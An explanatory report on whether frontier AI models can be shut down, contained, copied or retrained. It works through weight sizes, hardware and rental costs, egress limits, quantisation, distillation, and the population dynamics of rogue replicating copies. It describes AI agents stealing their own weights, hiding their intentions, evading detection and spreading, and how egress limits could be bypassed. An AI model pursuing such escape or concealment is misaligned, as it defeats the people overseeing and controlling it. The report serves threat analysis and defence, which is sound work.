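# Can frontier AI models be contained, copied, shut down or stripped of unwanted goals?

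## Models, copies and the ways of stopping one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. People use them to answer questions and write software, and increasingly let them act on computers with little supervision. If one of these models behaved dangerously, its owner or a government could try to confine it to the computers it runs on, prevent anyone from copying it, shut it down, or retrain it to remove the harmful behaviour while keeping its useful abilities. Legislators have taken up shutdown in particular. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting machines, recounts that a member of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

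Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg told Hall (2026) for *What even is an AI kill switch?* that one big switch shuts off every machine in a factory, but that for AI a kill switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". This is partly because of what a model is.

### What a model physically is

When a model isn't running, it is a set of files stored on disk. Training a neural network means adjusting numbers, called weights, until the network produces good outputs. The largest models can have trillions of weights. To run a model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for the arithmetic that neural networks require, and uses ordinary software to pass text in and out.

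Running the trained model is called inference. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next step. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes how, on a laptop, every step reads all the model's weights from memory. The weights don't change as the text grows. The software also keeps a growing cache of intermediate results so that the network doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Killing the process erases the cache, but anyone who still has the model's files can start the same model again.

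A copy is a stored set of a model's weights, and an instance is one running process that uses a copy. Starting another instance requires no new training, only the weights, the supporting software and suitable hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against measuring a system's power by counting copies, since each one needs computation, energy and maintenance to do anything.

An instance also doesn't correspond neatly to a conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which a server in New York handles one step of a conversation, a server in Texas handles the next, and a server in California handles the one after that. A single GPU may also serve many conversations at once. Someone who wants to unplug "the computer the AI is on" may find that no single machine fits that description.

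Claude illustrates the scale of deployment. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes Claude being served through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon and Google, on three families of chip. Amazon expected more than a million of its own chips to be training or running Claude by the end of 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, placed that cluster in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, with most of the chips doing inference. Claude is still a hosted model, which users can reach only through servers its owner has arranged. By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer may not know where the instances are.

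A model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a program that turns the text into actions. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends it. That program is conventional software, so it can be stopped by revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection. But it can also keep running after the model is shut down. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says the program is 20 to 30 lines of code, small enough to sit anywhere, and can switch to a rival company's model if the first becomes unavailable. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This seems too strong, because the program does nothing without a model to call, and a substitute model may be less able to continue the task or more likely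 to refuse it.

### Four things "switching it off" can mean

Suppose a company's agent, told to reconcile invoices, starts paying ones it should have queried. The company can stop just that task by killing the program or revoking its access to the bank. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Stopping the task doesn't reverse payments already made, and instructions already sent to other systems may still go through. If the company blocks only one tool, the program may retry or find another route. The model also remains available to other users.

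Withdrawing a model cuts off its users. The owner of a hosted model can do this alone and quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, which was possible because withdrawal leaves the weights in place. Unless someone forbids it, the owner can also keep running a withdrawn model internally, which is where developers test their newest systems. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but can't cut off people who already have the files.

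A full halt stops every running instance, including those the owner uses for research and further training. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" of this kind, covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. That limit matters because a developer cannot halt what it does not control. Even when a model is hosted, several parties control the means of stopping it. Perez lists six places at which someone can interrupt a running agent: the model's output, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. The model's owner typically controls the output and the model's servers, while the customer's side controls the agent's tools and a utility or data centre controls the electricity. In August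 2026, OpenAI carried out a pause that fell short of a full halt. It could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability, so it paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments. Development continued. Even if every instance had stopped, OpenAI could have restarted the model from its stored copies.

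Deletion removes that option. The owner would have to destroy the main files, the backups, the intermediate versions saved during training, the fine-tuned variants and any copies its cloud partners hold. It can delete the copies it knows about but cannot prove that no others exist, and it would still have the data, code and staff to train a similar model. Deletion also destroys evidence, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the weights and operating records when the government orders a stop.

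### Containment, goals and fine-tuning

Containment means keeping a model's files and actions within computers that its owner controls. The owner can run agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The owner can also set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the network in a given time, which slows any attempt to steal the model's weights.

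Emergency planners also use "containment" for a stage of the response after a system has escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates containing a rogue system from neutralising it and from the recovery that follows. If people have disabled networks to contain a system, they will badly want to restore them, and a surviving copy would benefit from staying inactive until they do. The only sure way to neutralise the threat is to leave the containment in place permanently, but the disruption would be extreme.

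"Goal" is harder to define, because programmers don't write goals into a language model. Developers choose the network's structure, the training material and a rule for scoring outputs, and training then adjusts the weights to raise the score. The result is a file of numbers, none of them marked "be helpful" or "avoid shutdown". One approach is to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do, as when people say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, whatever is inside it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They count an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action, can produce different actions in different settings, and persists while the action is under way.

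They then looked for such states in a coding model writing programs in several steps, such as one to check a list of words for palindromes. A set of 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) held an encoding of the next step. The researchers could use the output of those heads alone to get a plain-English description of that step three tokens before its code began, and the description was correct about nine times in ten. When they transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++.

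So at least some goals are physically present in the model and partly readable. But these were short-lived sub-goals spelled out in the prompt, and the model seemed to keep retrieving them from there. A lasting tendency that training has built into the weights may look different. Removing a goal may also be hard. When the researchers blocked those 122 heads from attending to the task, the model could still do most of it, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250.

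Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. An agent that fails at a task may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with harmful goals may behave well while that serves them. In one of their grid puzzles, the agent had to reach a target square, and the grid contained a key but no door to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Its moves alone don't show whether it had a goal of collecting keys or had misread the puzzle. Most experiments therefore have to define a misaligned goal modestly, as a stable tendency, which observers infer from behaviour, to work toward an outcome the developer did not intend.

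The usual tool for changing such a tendency is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The developer supplies examples of good responses, or rewards for them, and an algorithm calculates small changes to the weights that would make such responses more likely, applies them and repeats the process many times. Developers shape a model's helpful manner in this way. A model's skills and habits all share the same weights, so a change aimed at one can alter others. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code pushes a model into a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights, leaving any saved copies of the old set unchanged.

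### The argument about the plug

IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* describes "We can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers to fears about superhuman machines. Alan Turing had already raised the possibility. The AI scientist Yann LeCun made this point in a half-joking post that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that engineers would have to be as foolish as a carmaker who fitted "a 1000 HP engine that you can’t turn off and no brakes" to build machines that take over the world.

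No program runs without chips and electricity. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND who has studied worst cases, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." But he also called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system stays in data centres, but possibly infeasible once it has spread across personal computers. Unplugging works if people know which hardware to unplug, get there in time and are willing to do it. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest; they dispute whether people would meet all three conditions when a shutdown was needed.

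Oliver Sourbut's essay *Un-unpluggability* grew out of his answer to a question from UK Foreign Office officials about shutting down AI. Sourbut sets aside whether an AI would want to resist and considers what makes any system hard to turn off. A system may become powerful faster than people can react, or its growing power or harmful purpose may be concealed. It may have active defences, from weapons to propaganda. It may also spread, and things that replicate are notoriously hard to stamp out.

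Sourbut's remaining two properties, redundancy and dependence, don't require the machine to be cunning, and they answer LeCun most directly. Engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious defect, so they design large services to keep running when someone unplugs some of the machines. Good engineering can therefore make a system hard to unplug. This hinders outsiders, but not an owner who still holds the controls and can stop everything by command. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that US authorities could not lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly, and that backup supplies kept data centres running during two recent grid connection failures.

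People who depend on a model have a reason to oppose shutting it down. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security firm Illumio warns that if a business has built a model into its work, losing the model could disrupt that work overnight. Sourbut asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" is supposed to be, and expects the first real obstacles to shutdown to come from this dependence, including users' emotional attachment. Vermeer agrees that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial.

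*Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the most pessimistic version of the argument. It argues that companies are slow to switch off a source of revenue, and that when they have observed models planning to steal their own weights, they have found reasons to dismiss each case. It also argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its intentions until it had code running elsewhere, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. A record without incidents is not evidence for or against this concealment, because a capable deceiver and a harmless model would look alike. But people can test the steps in the plan. Somebody or something has to get the weights out, find hardware that can run them and keep the instances running while others hunt for them.

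Sourbut likewise uses analogies to list ways a shutdown could fail, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Better evidence has to come from narrower questions. Can a model, or a thief, move the weights to hardware outside the owner's control and run them there? Can people halt every instance, and does the model interfere when they try? Can further training remove an unwanted goal and leave the model's abilities intact? Would the people who can stop or retrain the model do so with customers and revenue at stake? The answers may differ. For example, an owner may refuse to switch off a model even if nobody can copy it.

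## What size, hardware and cost imply for copying a model

A model's size largely determines how hard it is for a thief, or an agent copying its own model, to move the weights and run them elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the best stand-in is a large open-weight model, whose files anyone can measure.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a suitable example. *Kimi K3* (2026), the July launch post, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The post also reports that K3 trailed the best closed models that month, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

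### From parameters to terabytes

Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights in four bits (half a byte) each, for a total of about 1.4 terabytes (TB). Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* gave the same estimate a week before the weights came out.

The published files come to 1.56 TB. An itemised list of their contents from the chip maker AMD (2026) accounts for the difference. K3 keeps about 2.72 trillion of its parameters in experts, sub-networks that each process only some of the text. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format gives every group of 32 expert weights a shared scaling factor, and these factors add about 85 gigabytes (GB). SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a profile by a chip research firm, notes that Moonshot left the attention layers and several smaller parts at higher precision. Those parts hold about 57 billion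 parameters, and at two bytes each they take up 114 GB instead of 29. The two additions bring the total from 1.39 TB (four bits for each of about 2.78 trillion parameters) to 1.56 TB. The 160 GB difference from the earlier estimate determines which machines can hold the model.

### Why the idle parameters still need fast memory

K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. For every token, a component called the router picks 16 of the 896 experts in each of these layers. According to Moonshot AI's model card, 104 billion parameters are active for any one token, under 4 per cent of the total. A machine running K3 can't necessarily get by with a similarly small fraction of the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

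The model can't run at any useful speed with only some of its experts in memory, because the router chooses experts again at every layer and for every token. AMD points out that different tokens use different experts, so the full set has to stay loaded. If an operator kept the experts on a solid-state drive that reads 10 GB a second, each token would take 2.6 seconds, because it needs 16/896 of the 1,446 GB of experts, or about 26 GB. An agent that wrote 50,000 tokens during a task would take a day and a half. Each of AMD's accelerators reads its memory at up to 8 TB a second, so eight could read the same 26 GB in under half a millisecond.

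Keeping the most frequently used experts in ordinary memory would help the slow machine somewhat, at least with a single user. Serving many users at once removes most of that advantage. If the experts for each request were chosen independently, 54 simultaneous requests would use about 62 per cent of the experts in a layer at every step.

### The smallest machine that works

Data-centre accelerators usually come eight to a machine. Eight with 192 GB of memory each have 1,536 GB in total, which would hold a 1.4 TB model but is about 25 GB too little for K3's actual weights, even before counting the cache that each conversation needs. Eight with 288 GB each have 2,304 GB. AMD ran K3 on eight of its 288 GB chips and calculated that the weights and a single conversation of a million tokens would fill about 71 per cent of the memory.

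vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used free program for running models, is less relaxed. It says K3 "can barely fit" in NVIDIA's eight-chip B300 machine. Both accounts can be right. AMD wanted to know whether the model would load and answer correctly, and made no claims about speed, while vLLM's developers were planning for many simultaneous users, each with a cache. NVIDIA's machine also has a little less room than its chips' nominal capacity suggests, since NVIDIA advertises 2.1 TB for it.

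K3 needs two machines when run on older chips. One user who ran it on 16 of NVIDIA's H200s reported on Moonshot AI's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the model was ready 13 minutes after a cold start. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 a second in total across 54 requests. vLLM's developers reached 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 newer GB300 chips, or 370 when a small helper model drafted tokens for K3 to check several at a time.

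These chips also need fast links. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of installation instructions, specifies InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network, when K3 runs across several machines. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips must combine their results about twice per layer, or 186 times per token. Over home internet connections with a delay of 20 milliseconds, these exchanges alone would add nearly four seconds per token. Giving each machine whole layers would require far fewer exchanges, but the H200 user found that this arrangement crashed in vLLM's July version. A copy of K3 could probably run across scattered computers, but slowly.

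Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators because larger groups of closely linked chips serve the model more efficiently. This advice is for businesses with many customers, but a thief can run a single working copy on eight.

The weights are also of little use without software that implements the model's particular design. vLLM's developers prepared for K3 before its release and had to rework part of the program's caching to support it. Even so, the H200 user hit a vLLM loading bug that put about 130 GB of weights on each chip instead of 98, leaving almost no room for conversations. A rival program, SGLang, worked after two fixes. Someone who stole a closed model would also need the owner's code for running it, or the skill to write a replacement. That code is tiny compared with the weights, so its size would not be an obstacle to copying it.

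### Rent and electricity

*AI Cloud pricing* from Nebius, a company that rents out accelerators, listed one B300 at $9.50 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, the eight B300s needed for the smallest practical copy of K3 cost $76 an hour, or about $1,800 a day or $55,000 a month.

| Rented chips | Can they hold K3? | Nebius' price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | No | $68 |
| 8 × B300 | Yes | $76 |
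| 16 × H200 | Yes | $86 |
| 16 × B200 | Yes | $136 |
| 64 × B300 | Yes, at the scale Moonshot recommends | $608 |

Prices vary between companies and from month to month. In July Verda, another rental company, was charging $11.69 an hour for a B300, or $94 an hour for eight. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that Nebius had charged $7.85 until October. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* described a 10 per cent fall in B300 contract prices during November. Elon Musk added that small blocks of chips were getting cheaper while large, well-connected ones were getting more expensive. He counts anything below about 5,000 chips as a small block, so even a copy running on 64 chips would need only a small one.

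Customers pay much less if they accept that the provider may take the machine back. Spheron, a vendor that tracks its competitors' prices, lists eight B300s at the cloud company CoreWeave for $35.84 an hour on these terms, and Nebius' interruptible price starts at $0.99 per chip, or about $8 for eight. An interruption may not be a serious obstacle if a copy can be running again on another machine in 15 minutes. Renting on this scale also doesn't require a long negotiation, since Verda lets customers start clusters of up to 144 chips themselves with no minimum term.

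Electricity is a minor part of the cost. NVIDIA says the B300 machine uses 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes use on average. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.45 an hour. A load that size would be inconspicuous in a large data centre but might stand out in a flat.

Another option is to buy the hardware. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user thought used data-centre chips for K3 would cost at least $350,000, while 16 linked NVIDIA desktop machines would cost about $100,000 but run more slowly. The user had seen such clusters work but had not yet run K3 on one.

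A small copy also costs more to run per token. At its fastest, the H200 set-up produced about 530,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost roughly $163 at Nebius' prices. Moonshot sells a million tokens of K3's output for $15. The user's throughput was still rising at 54 requests, so better tuning would narrow the gap, but a stray copy that had to fund itself by selling output would start with a large cost disadvantage.

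Storing a 1.56 TB copy without running it costs about $21 a month at Nebius' standard storage rate. The money needed to run it for a day would pay for years of storage.

### How long the transfer takes

K3's 1.56 TB is about 12.5 trillion bits, at eight bits per byte. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest possible transfer time. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up only 54 GB.

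| Connection | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 27-billion-parameter model (54 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 35 hours | 72 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 3.5 hours | 7 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 21 minutes | 43 seconds |

The smaller model fits on a single 80 GB accelerator, which Nebius rents for $4.50 an hour, so it needs no InfiniBand or second machine. At four bits per weight, it takes up about 14 GB and can run on a good gaming card. A model of that size is also much less capable than K3, so a test in which an agent copies one is weak evidence about whether the agent could have copied a frontier model.

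Every figure here grows in proportion to model size, so a larger closed model with 10 trillion parameters at four bits would occupy at least 5 TB. It would need three eight-chip B300 machines, at $228 an hour, and would take 11 hours to send at 1 Gbit/s. This is more demanding than K3 but still within reach of a well-funded criminal group. Size alone delays a thief with a fast connection by hours, so the owner would have to slow the connection to extend the delay to days or weeks.

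### Egress limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a security report published with Claude Opus 4, describes the egress limits Anthropic adopted, which cap how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. The weights are much larger than the text a hosted model sends to customers, so a limit can leave enough bandwidth for customers while making it very slow to send the weights out.

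K3 shows how large the gap can be. To make a theft of the model take at least 30 days, its owner would have to limit the connection to 4.8 Mbit/s, which is slower than most home broadband. At about four bytes per token, that connection could still carry 150,000 tokens of plain text a second, about as much as a thousand set-ups like the H200 user's produce together.

A limit of this kind only delays a theft, so someone still has to notice it. In a shorter summary, Anthropic explains that unusual bandwidth use can reveal an attempt, and that its security systems can then block the traffic. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. It called the 2025 version preliminary. Setting the limits also had the benefit of making staff find out what data was leaving and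 why.

The most obvious difficulty with limiting outbound data is that a popular service needs a high limit. A service that sends out 10 million tokens a second needs at least 320 Mbit/s, and a thief who could use all of that would have K3's weights in 11 hours. This would cut off the customers, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who used a tenth of the limit would need four and a half days, and the extra traffic might be mistaken for that of a busy week. Sending images, video and large files requires a still higher limit. The owner can set separate, tighter limits on the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief can't hide the copying in the rest of the company's traffic.

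An owner that serves its model from several companies' data centres has to send copies of the weights to each of them, and every transfer requires an exception to the limit or a route around it. Anthropic's report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. Anthropic required its cloud partners to adopt equivalent protections, so the weights are only as safe as the least careful partner keeps them. If an intruder or an agent with administrator's rights can change the limit, they don't have to wait 30 days to copy the weights.

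None of this applies to a thief who carries the weights out by hand. NVIDIA's B300 machine has eight internal 3.84 TB drives, each large enough to hold two copies of K3. Someone who drove one copy across town in two hours would move the data at an average of 1.7 Gbit/s without passing through any egress limit. Encryption can make a stolen drive useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. Anthropic planned for device theft and the coercion of employees, and it required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. But it did not intend this level of protection to withstand the most serious adversaries, namely state hackers who specifically target the company and insiders who already have access to the weights. It also suggested that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which is hard to reconcile with selling access to the model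 over the internet.

### Making the copy smaller

A thief can also shorten the transfer by shrinking the files. Ordinary file compression probably wouldn't help much, because finished weights contain few repeated patterns. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can make the files much smaller. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 TB and need five days to send at 100 Mbit/s. The published version, mostly at four bits, needs a day and a half. An intruder with enough computing power inside the owner's network could quantise the weights there and send only the smaller files.

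Quantisation reduces a model's accuracy because it rounds every weight to the nearest value available. The loss is greatest in models that reason at length. An InfoQ (2025) article on an earlier Kimi model explains that quantisation typically degrades models that write long outputs. One likely reason is that each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Moonshot addresses this with quantisation-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it. The company trained K3 this way from the first stage of fine-tuning onward. A stolen model that had never had such training would probably lose more ability when quantised, and repairing the loss would take further training.

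K3's weights already use the easy compression. Cutting its experts to two bits per weight would shrink the model to about 0.9 TB, small enough for eight H200s at $43 an hour. The users discussing K3's hardware needs on Hugging Face expected this to reduce the model's quality, but none had measured by how much. It is harder to say how far a thief could compress a leading closed model, because outsiders don't know how many bits each of its weights uses.

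Distillation is another way to shrink a model. Somebody collects a large number of the big model's answers and trains a smaller model, the student, to produce similar ones. The weights stay where they are, and an egress limit can't prevent this because it has to let the answers through. A billion tokens of output is about 4 GB, a four-hundredth of the size of K3's weights, and would cost $15,000 at Moonshot's price. To prevent distillation, the owner has to monitor what customers ask for.

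The result isn't a copy, however, because a student with 27 billion parameters has a hundredth of K3's capacity to store what it learns, and it learns only what the collected answers show. It can come close to K3 on the kinds of task that are common in its training set, but it is likely to lack K3's more obscure knowledge and the reliability that long tasks require.

vLLM's developers sped up K3 with a small helper model, whose results give a rough idea of how well a small model can imitate a large one. At each step the helper guesses the next seven tokens, and K3 keeps those that pass its check. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step in coding, but only 2.6 in creative writing. So a small model can match a large one's output for several tokens at a time where the text is predictable. These figures overstate what a student model running alone could do, because the helper works from K3's own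 internal states, which the student would not have. They also understate the quality of the helper's guesses, since a story can continue well in many ways and a rejected guess isn't necessarily a bad one.

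## Studies of stopping copies that nobody controls

If a thief runs a stolen model for profit, the police can arrest the thief and seize the machines. Copies that nobody controls would be harder to stop. In the scenario that researchers call rogue replication, an agent installs a model on machines outside its owner's control, and the new instances install more. Switching off one instance leaves the others running.

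Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI copy running outside human control, so all the work on removing such copies relies on estimates. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how investigators might detect AI systems outside human control, but had no confirmed incident on which to test its methods. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents its theory of how a population of these systems grows as a prediction made in advance.

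### How a model could end up with no owner

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, broke the scenario into steps in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An AI system earns money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, spends it on computing power, copies itself and adapts to obstacles. In November 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes re-examined these steps for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. They found no decisive barrier, although METR then gave the rogue replication threshold lower priority. The lack of a decisive barrier does not show how likely an agent is to complete every step. If there were five independent steps and each succeeded half the time, all five would succeed in about 3 per cent of attempts, though an agent may be able to retry.

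The model first has to reach hardware that nobody supervises. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that METR's framework does not require the model to steal its own weights or escape unaided. Crawley and Tanaka write that agents could use stolen account keys to run more instances of a hosted model, install an open-weight model on hacked machines, copy out their own weights, or recruit AI systems that are already running. A company can stop instances that depend on stolen keys by cancelling the keys, but it has no such control over a hacked machine that holds its own copy of the weights.

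The copy then has to pay for its hardware or steal it. A copy of Kimi K3 would need to earn about $1,800 a day to rent its eight chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives a much lower price, $1 to $2 an hour, for the single chip that a 27-billion-parameter model needs. An agent using that model could cover its rent with $50 a day from work or fraud, if it could find customers or victims by itself. Hijacking a server avoids the rent, but few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. The researchers expect finding suitable servers to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test this step, because they told their agents which machine to attack.

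Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it can help add others, so a machine that holds the weights but can't find another target doesn't count.

The copies also have to avoid removal, which current agents seem to be bad at. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the results are easy to check, but do significantly worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating adversaries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that hide better or earn more will outlast the rest, so the population should become harder to remove over time. But selection needs variation, and copies of one set of weights would at first differ only in their settings, instructions and hosts. Larger differences would require the copies to fine-tune themselves, which METR's 2023 paper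 listed as something a population might do if it had years to run.

### How fast people would have to remove the copies

Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies per period on average, and that people then find and remove a fraction *d* of the total. A population of *N* copies becomes *N*(1 + *b*)(1 − *d*), so it shrinks only if *d* exceeds *b*/(1 + *b*). People would have to remove more than a third of all copies each period if *b* is 0.5, and more than half if *b* is 1.

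Small differences in *d* matter a great deal over time. Starting from 1,000 copies with *b* = 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Share removed each period | Change per period | Copies after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +12.5% | about 10,500 |
| 30% | +5% | about 2,650 |
| 33.3% | none | 1,000 |
| 40% | −10% | about 120 |
| 50% | −25% | about 3 |

A single large sweep isn't enough unless it finds every copy. If people removed 99 per cent of 1,000 copies and then stopped looking, the remaining ten would be back above 1,000 after 12 periods.

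Chance helps the defenders early on, when there are few copies. Suppose that each copy has an even chance of making one new copy per period, and that every copy then has a 30 per cent chance of removal. The population grows by 5 per cent a period on average, but one that starts with a single copy still has about an 80 per cent chance of dying out. If it starts with ten copies, that chance falls to about 10 per cent.

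The time needed to copy a model puts an upper limit on *b*. In the experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A population that doubled every hour would grow from one copy to more than 16 million in a day, but the copies would run out of suitable machines long before that. Money and available hardware would therefore determine *b*, which would fall as easy targets became scarce.

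A company that deploys agents can also limit *b* in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on the number of agents, their resources and their total spending. These caps don't restrict copies on someone else's hardware, and the same paper argues that no party could then enforce a shutdown of the whole population.

Data on ordinary hacking give a rough starting point for *d*. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the security company Mandiant, reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. If half of all rogue copies also lasted at least 14 days, and the risk of removal stayed constant, people would remove about 5 per cent of them a day. The population would then grow if each copy made a new one more often than about once every 20 days, a rate hundreds of times slower than the copying speed in the experiments.

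Rogue copies might be easier to find than human intruders because they move very large files, keep accelerators busy and scan networks. And once defenders have found one copy, they know what to look for elsewhere. But the agents in the replication experiments used several transfer methods and configured each new machine differently, and data centres that do AI work routinely transfer large models. Mandiant's median also leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered.

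Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, think inference is the best place to look. They argue that an agent with frontier abilities has to send every reasoning step through one of a few cloud providers, which could notice unusual traffic. This works for agents that call a hosted model or run on rented machines, but less well for a copy that runs its own weights on a hijacked server. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can observe less as systems move from the cloud to local hardware. They rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected replication across infrastructure as low with public information but high with regulatory access to private data. *d* may therefore depend as much on who is allowed to see cloud companies' records as on how well the copies hide.

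In the removal model, *b* is the same for ten copies as for ten thousand. Crawley and Tanaka drop this assumption. In their theory, agents work together to break into new systems, dividing up the search and sharing what they discover, so larger groups succeed more often. A population below a critical size shrinks, while one above it grows, even if no individual agent has become more capable.

In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts and needs 20 per cent to break even. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2 per cent of its value, so the group breaks even at a critical size of about 463. Halving this assumed gain from collaboration raises the critical size to about 13,400, and doubling the gain lowers it to 86. Nobody has measured the gain for this kind of task. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once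 on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16. The theory also assumes that suitable machines don't run out and that defenders find a large population no more easily than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that either assumption may fail, which would slow or stop the growth. They recommend testing groups of increasing size in controlled environments, a recommendation that doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

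*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the mathematics of epidemics to a related problem, the spread of harmful behaviour between agents whose weights don't change. Its model has a reproduction number, like that of a disease. Limited capacity and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold for spread, so an operator has to estimate the reproduction number for each deployment rather than take it from a benchmark.

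### Three responses with global reach

If people failed to remove the copies early, governments might consider much cruder measures. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumed an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

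A nuclear warhead that explodes far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The fast first part of the pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy small electronic components. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts. Above a certain size, a larger bomb barely raises this peak, and the field from one explosion exceeds three quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at this strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover.

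The pulse might not destroy the machines running the copies. Buildings weaken it, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. Equipment attached to long cables is more exposed, so the pulse might wreck the power grid but leave the accelerators in a data centre intact. That could still cut off the copies' electricity once backup supplies ran out. But the pulse would also deprive people of the power, computers and communications they would need to deal with any surviving copies. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the pulse is viable and suggests that authorities who knew where the copies were would do better to cut the power there.

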